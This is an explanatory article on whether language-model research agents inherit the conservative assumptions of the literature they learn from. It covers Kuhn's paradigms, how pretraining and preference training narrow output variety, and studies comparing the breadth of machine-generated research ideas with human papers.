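# Whether language-model researchers inherit the assumptions of the literature they learn from

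## What does it mean for a research model to inherit a paradigm?

Paradigm conservatism is a tendency to propose, choose or approve research that keeps a field's current assumptions and methods. Historians and philosophers of science have long described it in human scientists. It is now a concern for language models too, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because they have begun to do research. A research agent is a language model that uses tools to read papers, propose an idea, code and run a test, and write up the result.

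A research model learned what research looks like from published papers. Along with facts, it may have picked up a sense of which questions are respectable, which methods are normal and what counts as a result. Answering whether it did requires evidence, but also depends on what "inherit" means, since people who worry about this often mean different things by it.

### Paradigms and normal science

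The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is the set of shared assumptions, methods, standards and model achievements that a research community uses to decide which questions and answers count. Much of its influence comes from the model achievements, which Kuhn called exemplars. These are solved problems so impressive that other scientists copy them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the same exemplar that suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them also supplies the standard by which colleagues judge a solution.

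Kuhn called work inside a paradigm normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. Scientists assume that a solution exists and that familiar tools will reach it. They do not aim for surprises, and when a project's results fall outside the expected range, they usually consider it the scientist's failure. They first ignore anomalies or explain them away. A field loses confidence and looks for a new paradigm only when troublesome anomalies accumulate. Kuhn called this a scientific revolution.

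In the eighteenth century, scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some of them suggested changing the inverse-square law at short distances. The field was right to keep the law, and in 1750 one scientist found out how to apply it successfully. A research model that sticks to its field's methods may likewise be showing good judgement, so this behaviour is harder to interpret than it looks.

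Kuhn's account of how scientists learn a paradigm makes it natural to worry that language models inherit one too. He argued that scientists seldom learn their paradigm as a list of rules. They work from models that they acquire through education and later "exposure to the literature", often without knowing what gave those models their status. A language model also learns from many examples without a rulebook. The analogy is imperfect because Kuhn's student also does exercises with pencil, paper and laboratory instruments, whereas a language model starts with the literature alone.

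Machine learning is a convenient example of a paradigm. Its leading systems are neural networks, functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers set the weights by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Most language models are transformers, networks that process each word using information from the words around it. Researchers expect such networks to improve with scaling, meaning more weights, data and computing power, and they measure improvement by the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. They can immediately recognise a proposal that raises a transformer's benchmark score by two points as a contribution, but not a proposal to do without gradient descent, which might lose on every benchmark for its first five years.

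Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, worked out the comparison with Kuhn in detail. Researchers commit to a type of model, such as deep learning (neural networks with many layers). This commitment influences which problems they pick, limits where they look for solutions, and brings in the hardware, software and data that type of model needs. Dotan and Milli also saw a difference from physics. A type of model is not a theory of the world, so its supporters and their rivals can understand one another, but they disagree about which tests matter. In machine learning, then, a paradigm consists mostly of methods and standards.

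*The Denario project* (2025) also uses Kuhn's vocabulary, but to present language models as possible catalysts of a paradigm shift, on the grounds that they change what it means to do science. That could be true even if every paper the models write accepts the assumptions of its own field.

### How developers make a language model

Training begins with text prediction, or pretraining. The model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole:

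P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make each token that came next in the training text more probable. It does not check whether a passage is true or its method is sound.

All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction task on requests paired with good responses. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and moves probability toward the chosen one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common variant in which a fixed rule determines the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

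Real training recipes have more stages than this outline suggests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3, a family of openly documented transformers with 7 and 32 billion weights, went through pretraining, a further round of "mid-training" and an extension to longer texts before post-training. The stages and their order also vary. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimization, and one version of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning. Noticing a conservative habit in a finished model is therefore not enough to tell which stage produced it.

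### Prior, support and mode collapse

A model's prior is the set of probabilities that it gives to possible outputs before any training on the task in question. Suppose that a model, asked for a research idea, abandons its field's main method with probability p = 0.001. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which comes to about 10% for a hundred attempts and 63% for a thousand. If p were one in a billion, a thousand attempts would give roughly one chance in a million.

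The support is the set of outputs to which the model gives more than negligible probability. The threshold is not simply zero because a standard language model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, so in the strict mathematical sense it could produce any idea. The practical question is whether the idea would turn up within a feasible number of attempts, and whether anyone would recognise it among the rest.

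Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few high-probability types when many others would be acceptable. A model that answers every request for a research idea with one of four templates has collapsed, even if it still gives other ideas some probability and a differently worded request would elicit them. If one approach is far better than the others, a lopsided prior is appropriate, and a model that keeps naming that approach has not collapsed. Post-training can concentrate a prior further, so a finished model's ideas may be less varied than those in the texts it learned from.

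### Five claims that often travel together

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, doubts that language models are able to make the leap that special relativity required, since they recombine what they learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon what he had learned. In the same passage, Jeannot also warns about their inclination, since paradigm shifts may grow rarer if systems are optimized to work within existing frameworks. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, moves from the claim that training locks models into the vocabulary of their data, to the claim that automated scientists must judge proposals by their fit with existing science, and then to convergence on known solutions. Each of these claims may be right, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

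The table gives each claim a separate name. In it, "seed literature" means the papers a model receives as the starting point for a new idea.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching | The model's ideas resemble one another | Its ideas fall into fewer distinct types than the same number of ideas from separate human researchers | Its ideas fall into as many types, or more |
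| Closeness to the seed literature | Ideas stay near the papers in the request | New papers pull the ideas along, and the ideas lie nearer to the papers than human ideas from the same reading | The ideas range as far from the papers as human ideas do |
| Preference for popular methods | Among methods it knows, the model picks the common ones | It picks the common method even when a rarer one has equal or better results | Its choices follow the results, however many papers use each method |
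| Approval of the familiar | As a judge, the model favours conventional work | It marks down an unconventional proposal beside a conventional one of equal merit | Its ratings predict later success equally well for both, with no lean toward the conventional |
| Confinement | The model cannot produce an idea from outside its paradigm | No such idea appears in a huge number of attempts, with varied requests and extra training | One clear case |

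Confinement is the only one of the five claims that a single good counterexample can refute, though no finite number of failures can prove it. The other four are matters of degree and mean little without a comparison, usually with people who had the same task and had read the same material.

### An invented case from 2011

Image recognition around 2011 shows how the claims differ. In the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The best entry of 2011 had an error of 25.8%, according to the organisers' account in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Like most systems of the time, it relied on hand-designed features, which are numerical summaries of an image that people had worked out in advance. Only the final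 sorting step learned from data. Papers that described a new set of features and the improved results it gave were a prominent genre, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

Convolutional networks, neural networks that learn their own features from the pixels, were a published alternative. Their literature went back to the 1980s, and in lecture slides LeCun (2010) listed applications to handwriting, faces and everyday objects. But according to Dotan and Milli, no team entered a deep network in the challenge in 2010 or 2011. One team did in 2012 and won with an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network.

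In a hypothetical example, a laboratory in early 2011 has a modern language model trained only on text from before then. The laboratory gives the model ten recent papers on hand-designed features and asks for 200 ways to lower the ImageNet error.

How varied a research model's proposals are is a separate matter from how conservative they are. If asked for 200 ideas in image recognition just before convolutional networks took over, a model might propose 200 quite different features, based on colour, texture, outlines and so on. A count of distinct ideas would show no bunching, yet every proposal would belong to the old paradigm. The model might instead propose 200 variations on "train a large convolutional network on graphics processors", which would be extreme bunching around the approach that was about to win.

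If the laboratory now replaces the ten papers it gave the model with ten on convolutional networks, the model's proposals change to match. The model stays close to the papers it is given, but its conservatism comes from that reading list, which a person can change.

Suppose instead that three of the original 200 proposals involve convolutional networks. The laboratory has computing time for one project and tells the model to choose, and the model picks a new hand-designed feature. It might be favoring popular methods, or it might equally be making a sensible bet, because hand-designed features held the best results on this test and several of the techniques that make deep networks trainable were missing or very new. To find out which, the laboratory could have the model choose between two made-up methods with identical results, one with 500 papers behind it and the other with five, then swap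 the paper counts and have it choose again. If it picks the method with more papers both times, popularity is influencing its choice.

A second copy of the model could act as referee and turn down the three unusual proposals because they need a million labelled images. That objection was reasonable by the standards of 2011. The better-established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010, and sceptics had asked the creators of ImageNet why anyone would attempt thousands of categories before mastering one. The standards themselves changed after 2012, when researchers came to expect progress from larger datasets and more computing. A referee that prefers familiar ideas can thus reject a proposer's unusual ones, and an outsider who sees only the surviving proposals will blame the proposer for being too conventional.

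Those three proposals show that the model is not confined to its field's dominant method. They show little more than that, because the model had read about convolutional networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would have been harder to propose. The organisers singled it out as a novelty of the 2012 winner, though it was built from parts that any neural-network researcher knew. An idea for which the existing literature has no concepts would be harder still, and success with convolutional networks is no evidence that the model could propose one. Failure to propose a convolutional network would also be weak evidence that the model is confined. If it proposes one once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 200 will contain none about 82% of the time. The human contestants of 2010 and 2011 also entered none, and some of them had surely read the same papers.

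## How could training on published work pass on its assumptions?

By early 2011, the literature on image recognition contained far more about hand-designed features than about convolutional networks. A language model trained to predict that text would have reproduced the imbalance in its probabilities. Papers in the prompt could add to the imbalance, and training on human preferences could amplify it.

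### Text prediction and the missing failures

Suppose that 1,000 passages in the training text reach the same point, "to lower the error, we propose". Of these, 950 continue with a new hand-designed feature and 50 with a convolutional network. If the model gives the first continuation probability q, training maximises

0.95 log q + 0.05 log(1 − q)

which is largest at q = 0.95. The model's probability ends up equal to the frequency in the text, and the error rates of the two methods appear nowhere in the calculation. Few real contexts recur word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar ones and the match is looser.

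The probabilities a model states can be fairly close to the frequencies in pretraining text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with a probability for each, and averaged ten answers. They compared the result with how often the states appear in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text that stood in for Claude's own. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical, was 0.12. Models that were asked only to name a state kept answering California or Texas.

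Published work is also a skewed sample of what researchers try, because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report successes and leave failures unpublished. If 1,000 teams try method A and one in ten succeeds, while 50 teams try method B and one in five succeeds, publishing only the successes produces 100 papers on A and 10 on B. Although B worked twice as often, a model trained on those papers will favor A ten to one.

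Unpublished failures can also make a model look more original than it is. If nobody wrote up a dead end, the model may propose it again, and a literature search will find no precedent. When researchers abandon a line of work, papers on it stop appearing, whether the idea was wrong or only needed a faster computer. A model that learns from the papers therefore has little evidence about which abandoned ideas deserve another try.

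### Papers in the prompt

A language model predicts text from everything in its prompt, including any papers. A model might be nine times as likely to propose a hand-designed feature as a convolutional network. If a reading list of ten recent feature papers is ten times as likely to precede a proposal for another feature as one for a convolutional network, then by Bayes's rule adding that list to the prompt raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1. Ten papers on convolutional networks instead, with an equally strong association in the other direction, would lower the odds to roughly even.

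A research agent often compiles its own reading list, and a search tool that ranks papers by citations will mostly return papers that take the popular approach. The field's imbalance then affects the agent through both its training and the papers it reads.

### How preference training sharpens a distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for departing from the model it started as. Write π_ref(y) for the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) for the new model's, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

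Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is π = π\*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common shortcut that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It is meant to reach the same optimum.

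Zhang and colleagues then suppose that raters reward two things at once, the true quality of a response and its familiarity. They measure familiarity by the log-probability under the starting model:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Dividing the familiarity term by β and exponentiating it gives π_ref(y)^(α/β), which merges with the π_ref(y) already in the formula:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

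If α is positive, the exponent exceeds one and the distribution becomes more peaked. Take three equally good ideas and let α equal β, so that the exponent is 2:

| Idea | Probability before | Squared | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Less common | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The odds of the standard idea against the rare one rise from 6:1 to 36:1, even though the two are equally good. To keep its original odds, the rare idea would have to be better by α ln 6, or about 1.8α. The proportional drop in probability is larger for rarer ideas. If an idea has probability 0.001 and a single standard idea has the remaining 0.999, the rare idea's probability falls to about one in a million, and the chance of seeing it in a thousand attempts drops from 63% to 0.1%. If a prompt made the odds 90:1 for the standard idea, the same exponent would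 raise them to 8,100:1.

Sharpening leaves some probability on every option that the starting model could produce, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a corollary of the same optimum. This route therefore leads to a strong preference for popular methods rather than strict confinement to them, although a laboratory with a limited budget may in practice never see an idea that has a one-in-a-million chance of being produced. Whether further training can bring such an idea back is an empirical question.

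A distribution can concentrate even when raters are unbiased. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the training target itself tends to concentrate under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. In the formula above, with α = 0 and equal rewards, the three ideas stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training does not make the rare one more likely. With a weak penalty of β = 0.01, even a small reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148.

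### Do raters prefer typical text?

The argument holds only if α is positive. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response that was more probable under a base model (one with no post-training) also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

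They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

I would not be safe to conclude from these figures that raters dislike unconventional research.

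The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, so one can't put 0.57 directly into the exponent. Predictable prose may also be clearer, and clarity is a part of helpfulness that a correctness score doesn't measure. Most importantly, the measure concerns wording, so an unorthodox idea in plain English can be more probable per token than an orthodox one in tangled jargon.

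### Which stage of training narrows the output?

If raters' taste were the main cause, most of the loss of variety would occur during preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 through each stage. On 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt and compared the responses' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The percentages below are changes in the average distance between responses, relative to the base model.

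| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the damage, and no rater compares responses at that stage. Think was trained on worked solutions from just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. The teacher models had themselves been post-trained, so they could have passed on some of the raters' preferences, but the experiment does not test that.

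Other results differ on which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, another openly documented family, and found 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the variety, so even in their own data, preferences leave a large part of the loss unexplained. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that two model families' stories became more predictable to an outside model, and that almost all of the increase came with fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias is best regarded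 as one contributor to the loss of variety, and its share depends on how the model is trained.

Some narrowing is an improvement, because some of the variety lost consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which attributes narrowing to alignment training, likewise found that models more often wrote efficient code as a result. In research, however, whoever supplies the training examples may be unable to tell a promising unorthodox idea from a mistake.

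### Different models, similar answers

A laboratory might consult several models to avoid relying on the habits of one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give different answers. They collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer from logs of real conversations, and chose 100 for close study. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each of these 25 answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

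The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means identical embeddings. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family returned identical mottos for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible reasons, but did not test either.

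Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the numbers lack a fair comparison. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme next to the figure for answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of them above 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, which is still an excess but a much smaller one than the first comparison implied.

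In responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with their critics, 90.2% used the river metaphor and only 3.3% used weaving, while dozens of other images appeared a few times each. Describing the metaphors as two groups therefore understates both the river's dominance and the variety among the rest. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit. Even if so, the concern about inherited assumptions would remain, because it is that models will faithfully copy a field's habits. The excess similarity suggests that five models from five companies count as fewer than five independent colleagues, though these were everyday requests, not research problems.

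### Asking for the less likely answers

The training text also contains dissent, including critiques of dominant methods, manifestos for abandoned programmes and histories of scientific revolutions. A model may therefore be able to produce many minority ideas that rarely appear in its replies. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is meant to elicit them. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, rather than one joke, and can add that every probability should be below, say, 10%. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke will typically give the most typical one, but when asked for a distribution it will typically give a range of jokes.

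In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. On Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct requests. More capable models gained more, but weaker ones sometimes wrote worse.

Asking a model for a list of answers may matter more than asking it to state their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed similarly to a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request reached 93% coverage on a set of simple questions, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 78%. When Zhang and colleagues had people rate the dissimilarity of jokes on a four-point scale, direct requests scored 1.83, a simple list 2.93, and a list with probabilities 3.01, so the list alone achieved nearly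 all of the gain. For stories, however, adding probabilities helped, while a list alone made little difference.

Either way, the model was capable of the variety, and other experiments support this. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Each model used at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of the rhymes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can describe a spread of survey opinions, but their individual answers don't reproduce it. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, simply told three models to make each response stand out from others they might give. The responses became more varied and scored higher on automatic measures of quality.

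Research problems are a closer test of scientific assumptions than rhymes and slogans. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) gave models 50 of them. When they asked only for solutions, a model acting as judge rated between 2% and 9% of the solutions as novel. When they had the models first find a problem with the same structure in another field, the figure rose to between 50% and 69%. One analogy matched locating electrical sources in the brain with locating earthquakes, and led to an algorithm from seismology. This departs from one field's habits, but it uses a method that another field had already published.

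Ideas that a whole field rejected are harder to recover this way, because most of what a model reads about them comes from later authors who explain why they failed. Kuhn also observed that textbooks written after a scientific revolution tend to obscure that it happened. A model can probably state the case for an abandoned programme if asked, but the person who writes a research agent's instructions usually works within the current paradigm and has little reason to ask.

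## Are machine-generated research ideas narrower than human ones?

A model can propose an idea that experts admire and still produce a narrow range of ideas, which becomes visible only when someone asks it many times. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found signs of both in a 2024 study with more than 100 language-technology researchers. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: experts could find the model's ideas novel, but the ideas were less feasible and limited in variety.

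Newer models still repeat themselves. Shen and colleagues collected 150 solutions to each of their research problems from three models. Without the analogy method, 86 to 98 of the 150 were unique, and many of those were close variants. The Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a set contains, averaged 5.8 for a plain request. Some of this repetition is sensible, such as suggesting AlphaFold when asked how to predict a protein's shape, so the counts need to be compared with those for human solutions.

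### Breadth and distance in twelve fields

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 machine-generated ideas with human papers across 155 research areas in 12 fields. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 (the seed literature). Five language models generated the ideas in five frameworks, all of which asked for novelty. Zero-shot asked for one idea in a single step. The other four frameworks could also search for papers available at the time. AI Scientist had the model revise its own idea, ResearchAgent planned in stages, Agent Laboratory simulated a dialogue between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist ran a tournament between hypotheses.

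Breadth is the average distance between two ideas in the same research area:

Breadth = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of ideas and eᵢ is the embedding of idea i, scaled to length one, so identical embeddings have a distance of zero. Machine ideas averaged 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.599 average for an equal number of seed papers. The machine ideas were less spread out for every framework, every model and 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were 0.008 broader, but the difference was not statistically significant.

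The study's design would produce some of this gap. An idea that draws on five papers is a kind of average of them, and averages vary less than their inputs. Human researchers who had to start from the same five abstracts might also produce similar ideas. Later human papers that built on the seed papers would have been a closer comparison than the seed papers themselves, and Tang and Yang did use such papers for their other measures.

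The second measure, exploration distance, is the distance from an idea to the centre of its five seed papers. Machine ideas averaged 0.322, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five averaged 0.410. This gap appeared in all 12 fields, including mathematics.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose that any two papers in an area, seeds included, have a similarity of s = 1 − 0.599 = 0.401. A seed paper's distance from the centre of its own set is then 1 − √((1 + 4s)/5), or about 0.28, and any other paper's distance from that centre is 1 − 5s/√(5 + 20s), or about 0.44. The machine ideas were therefore not much farther out than the seed papers would be, while the human papers were nearly as far out as a paper picked at random from the area. The human figure is partly due to counting any paper that cites one of the five seeds as a successor, even if it cites the seed only in passing,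 perhaps for a dataset.

The models were also following instructions. ResearchAgent's prompt tells the model to keep one seed paper as the "focal point", and the Zero-shot prompt asks for an idea "grounded in the literature above". The differences between frameworks suggest that wording and tools matter:

| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 |
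| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Agent Laboratory's ideas were the farthest from the seed papers and also the most alike. Its prompt may explain both results. The prompt comes from machine-learning research and includes a question about which machine-learning models the plan will use, whatever the field. If ideas about parasites and pancreatic cancer all involve training a classifier, they will be far from their seed papers and close to one another. Tang and Yang did not test this explanation, but the result shows that ideas can be similar to one another without being close to the seed literature.

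The third measure, frontier alignment, is the share of a field's top 10% most frequent keywords in the following year's papers that a set of ideas covers. Machine ideas together covered 28.5%, and the later human papers covered 36.5%. This is a poor test of conservatism because it rewards agreement with next year's popular topics, so a proposal ten years ahead of its field would score nothing. The result does count against the idea that models just repeat whatever is fashionable, since they seem instead to have continued the five papers they were given.

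Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and the machine ideas scored lower. But this result is weak evidence, because when they tried the method on human papers, its estimates correlated with the papers' actual citations at only 0.155.

Only 10.5% of the machine ideas posed a research question absent from the five seed papers, while 90.4% introduced a method absent from them. In one example, the seed papers were about learning long-range connections in graphs, which are networks of linked points. Two of the titles mentioned random walks and diffusion, and another introduced a method built on polynomials. All five frameworks proposed another neural network for the same problem, and each design used random walks, polynomials or both.

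Accepting the question and varying the methods is close to what Kuhn called normal science. But we have no matching count for human papers, and most of them probably also take their questions from earlier work. A method that is new relative to five abstracts may still be standard in the field.

### Too many bridges

Embeddings show that ideas are close together but not what they have in common. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas by type instead. They took 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified several earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed one idea.

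Chen and colleagues labelled every idea on two axes, opportunity and method, with seven types on each. The opportunity is the reason the work is needed, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, or separate literatures that could be connected. The method is the kind of contribution the work makes, such as a synthesis of earlier approaches, a formal derivation, or a new measurement.

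To measure how evenly ideas spread over the seven types on an axis, they used normalized entropy:

H = −(1 / log 7) × Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of ideas of type c. H is 1 when all seven types are equally common and 0 when every idea is of the same type. If half of the ideas were of one type and the rest were spread evenly over the other six, H would be about 0.82.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
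|---|---|---|
| Opportunity is to connect separate literatures | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Entropy of opportunities | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Machine proposals thus typically combine two lines of work on the grounds that they have developed separately. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to a one-sentence summary, "integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the human ones. Human ideas more often replaced a component (9.13% against 0.92%) or separated two things that earlier work had treated together (2.33% against 0.21%). Given the same earlier works, the two models' ideas also resembled each other more (similarity 0.83) than either resembled the human idea (0.72 and 0.78).

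GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels. Two of the researchers checked its work on 150 papers, and agreement was high, at 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they could see the model's labels while judging them, and they had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories, so these figures are probably too high. Modest labelling errors would still not explain the gap between 12% and 47%.

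A more serious concern is that the task itself may encourage bridging, because combining the papers is the obvious way to use all six when the model isn't told why they were grouped. The prompt also described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and told it to "synthesize the research gap". Chen and colleagues tried a version without those words. The share of bridging ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording explains little. But both versions still asked for one idea based on a set of papers.

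Chen and colleagues worked backwards from each finished paper and selected the earlier works that best explained it, so the human authors never did the task set for the models. This method favours the human idea on any measure of how well an idea fits its sources. Their score rises when an idea lies near the centre of its sources and draws on them evenly, and human ideas scored higher than those of the two models tested. Tang and Yang, who chose the seed papers first and then looked for successors, found human work farther from the centre. Whether people or models stay closer to their sources therefore depends partly on who chooses those sources and when.

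### Raw ideas and published papers

Both comparisons set unfiltered machine output against work that had passed through several filters. Researchers drop most of their ideas before writing anything and others after experiments, and referees reject some of the rest. The researchers who wrote those 11,683 papers may have thought of many bridges and discarded them as too obvious.

If half of researchers' raw ideas were bridges, this filter would have to make a bridge about seven times less likely than other ideas to reach publication for the published share to fall to 12.1%. That is possible, but nobody has measured it. But referees also reject strange ideas, which would make the published record less varied than what researchers think up. A fairer test would compare models' ideas with those in researchers' notebooks, or with proposals that people wrote from the same reading on the same afternoon.

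The human papers came from thousands of teams with different training, equipment and motives, whereas each set of machine ideas came from one model. A single professor asked for 11,683 ideas would probably also reuse a few favourite approaches. Comparing a model with a community is the right way to predict what happens if a whole field consults the same model, but it doesn't show whether a model is narrower than an individual scientist.

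The choice of models also limits the results. Four of the five models in Tang and Yang's comparison were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, and those runs all used seed papers from 2022. Chen and colleagues included stronger systems, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closest to the human distribution. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

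Still, neither dataset suggests that greater capability alone widens the range of ideas. GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models Tang and Yang tested, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. In each family, the larger model spread its ideas less evenly over the seven opportunities, though two of the larger models spread theirs slightly more evenly on the method axis.

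Neither type of measurement shows whether an idea keeps its field's assumptions. Proposals to train the same network with and without gradient descent share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close. Sorting ideas into the fourteen types doesn't separate them by assumptions either. Connecting two literatures, for example, can be a cliché or can start a new paradigm, as when an image-recognition researcher in 2011 borrowed from the neural-network literature. There is good evidence that machine ideas cluster in their wording and type of contribution, but only indirect evidence that they inherit assumptions.

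### What 936 agents did with twelve weeks

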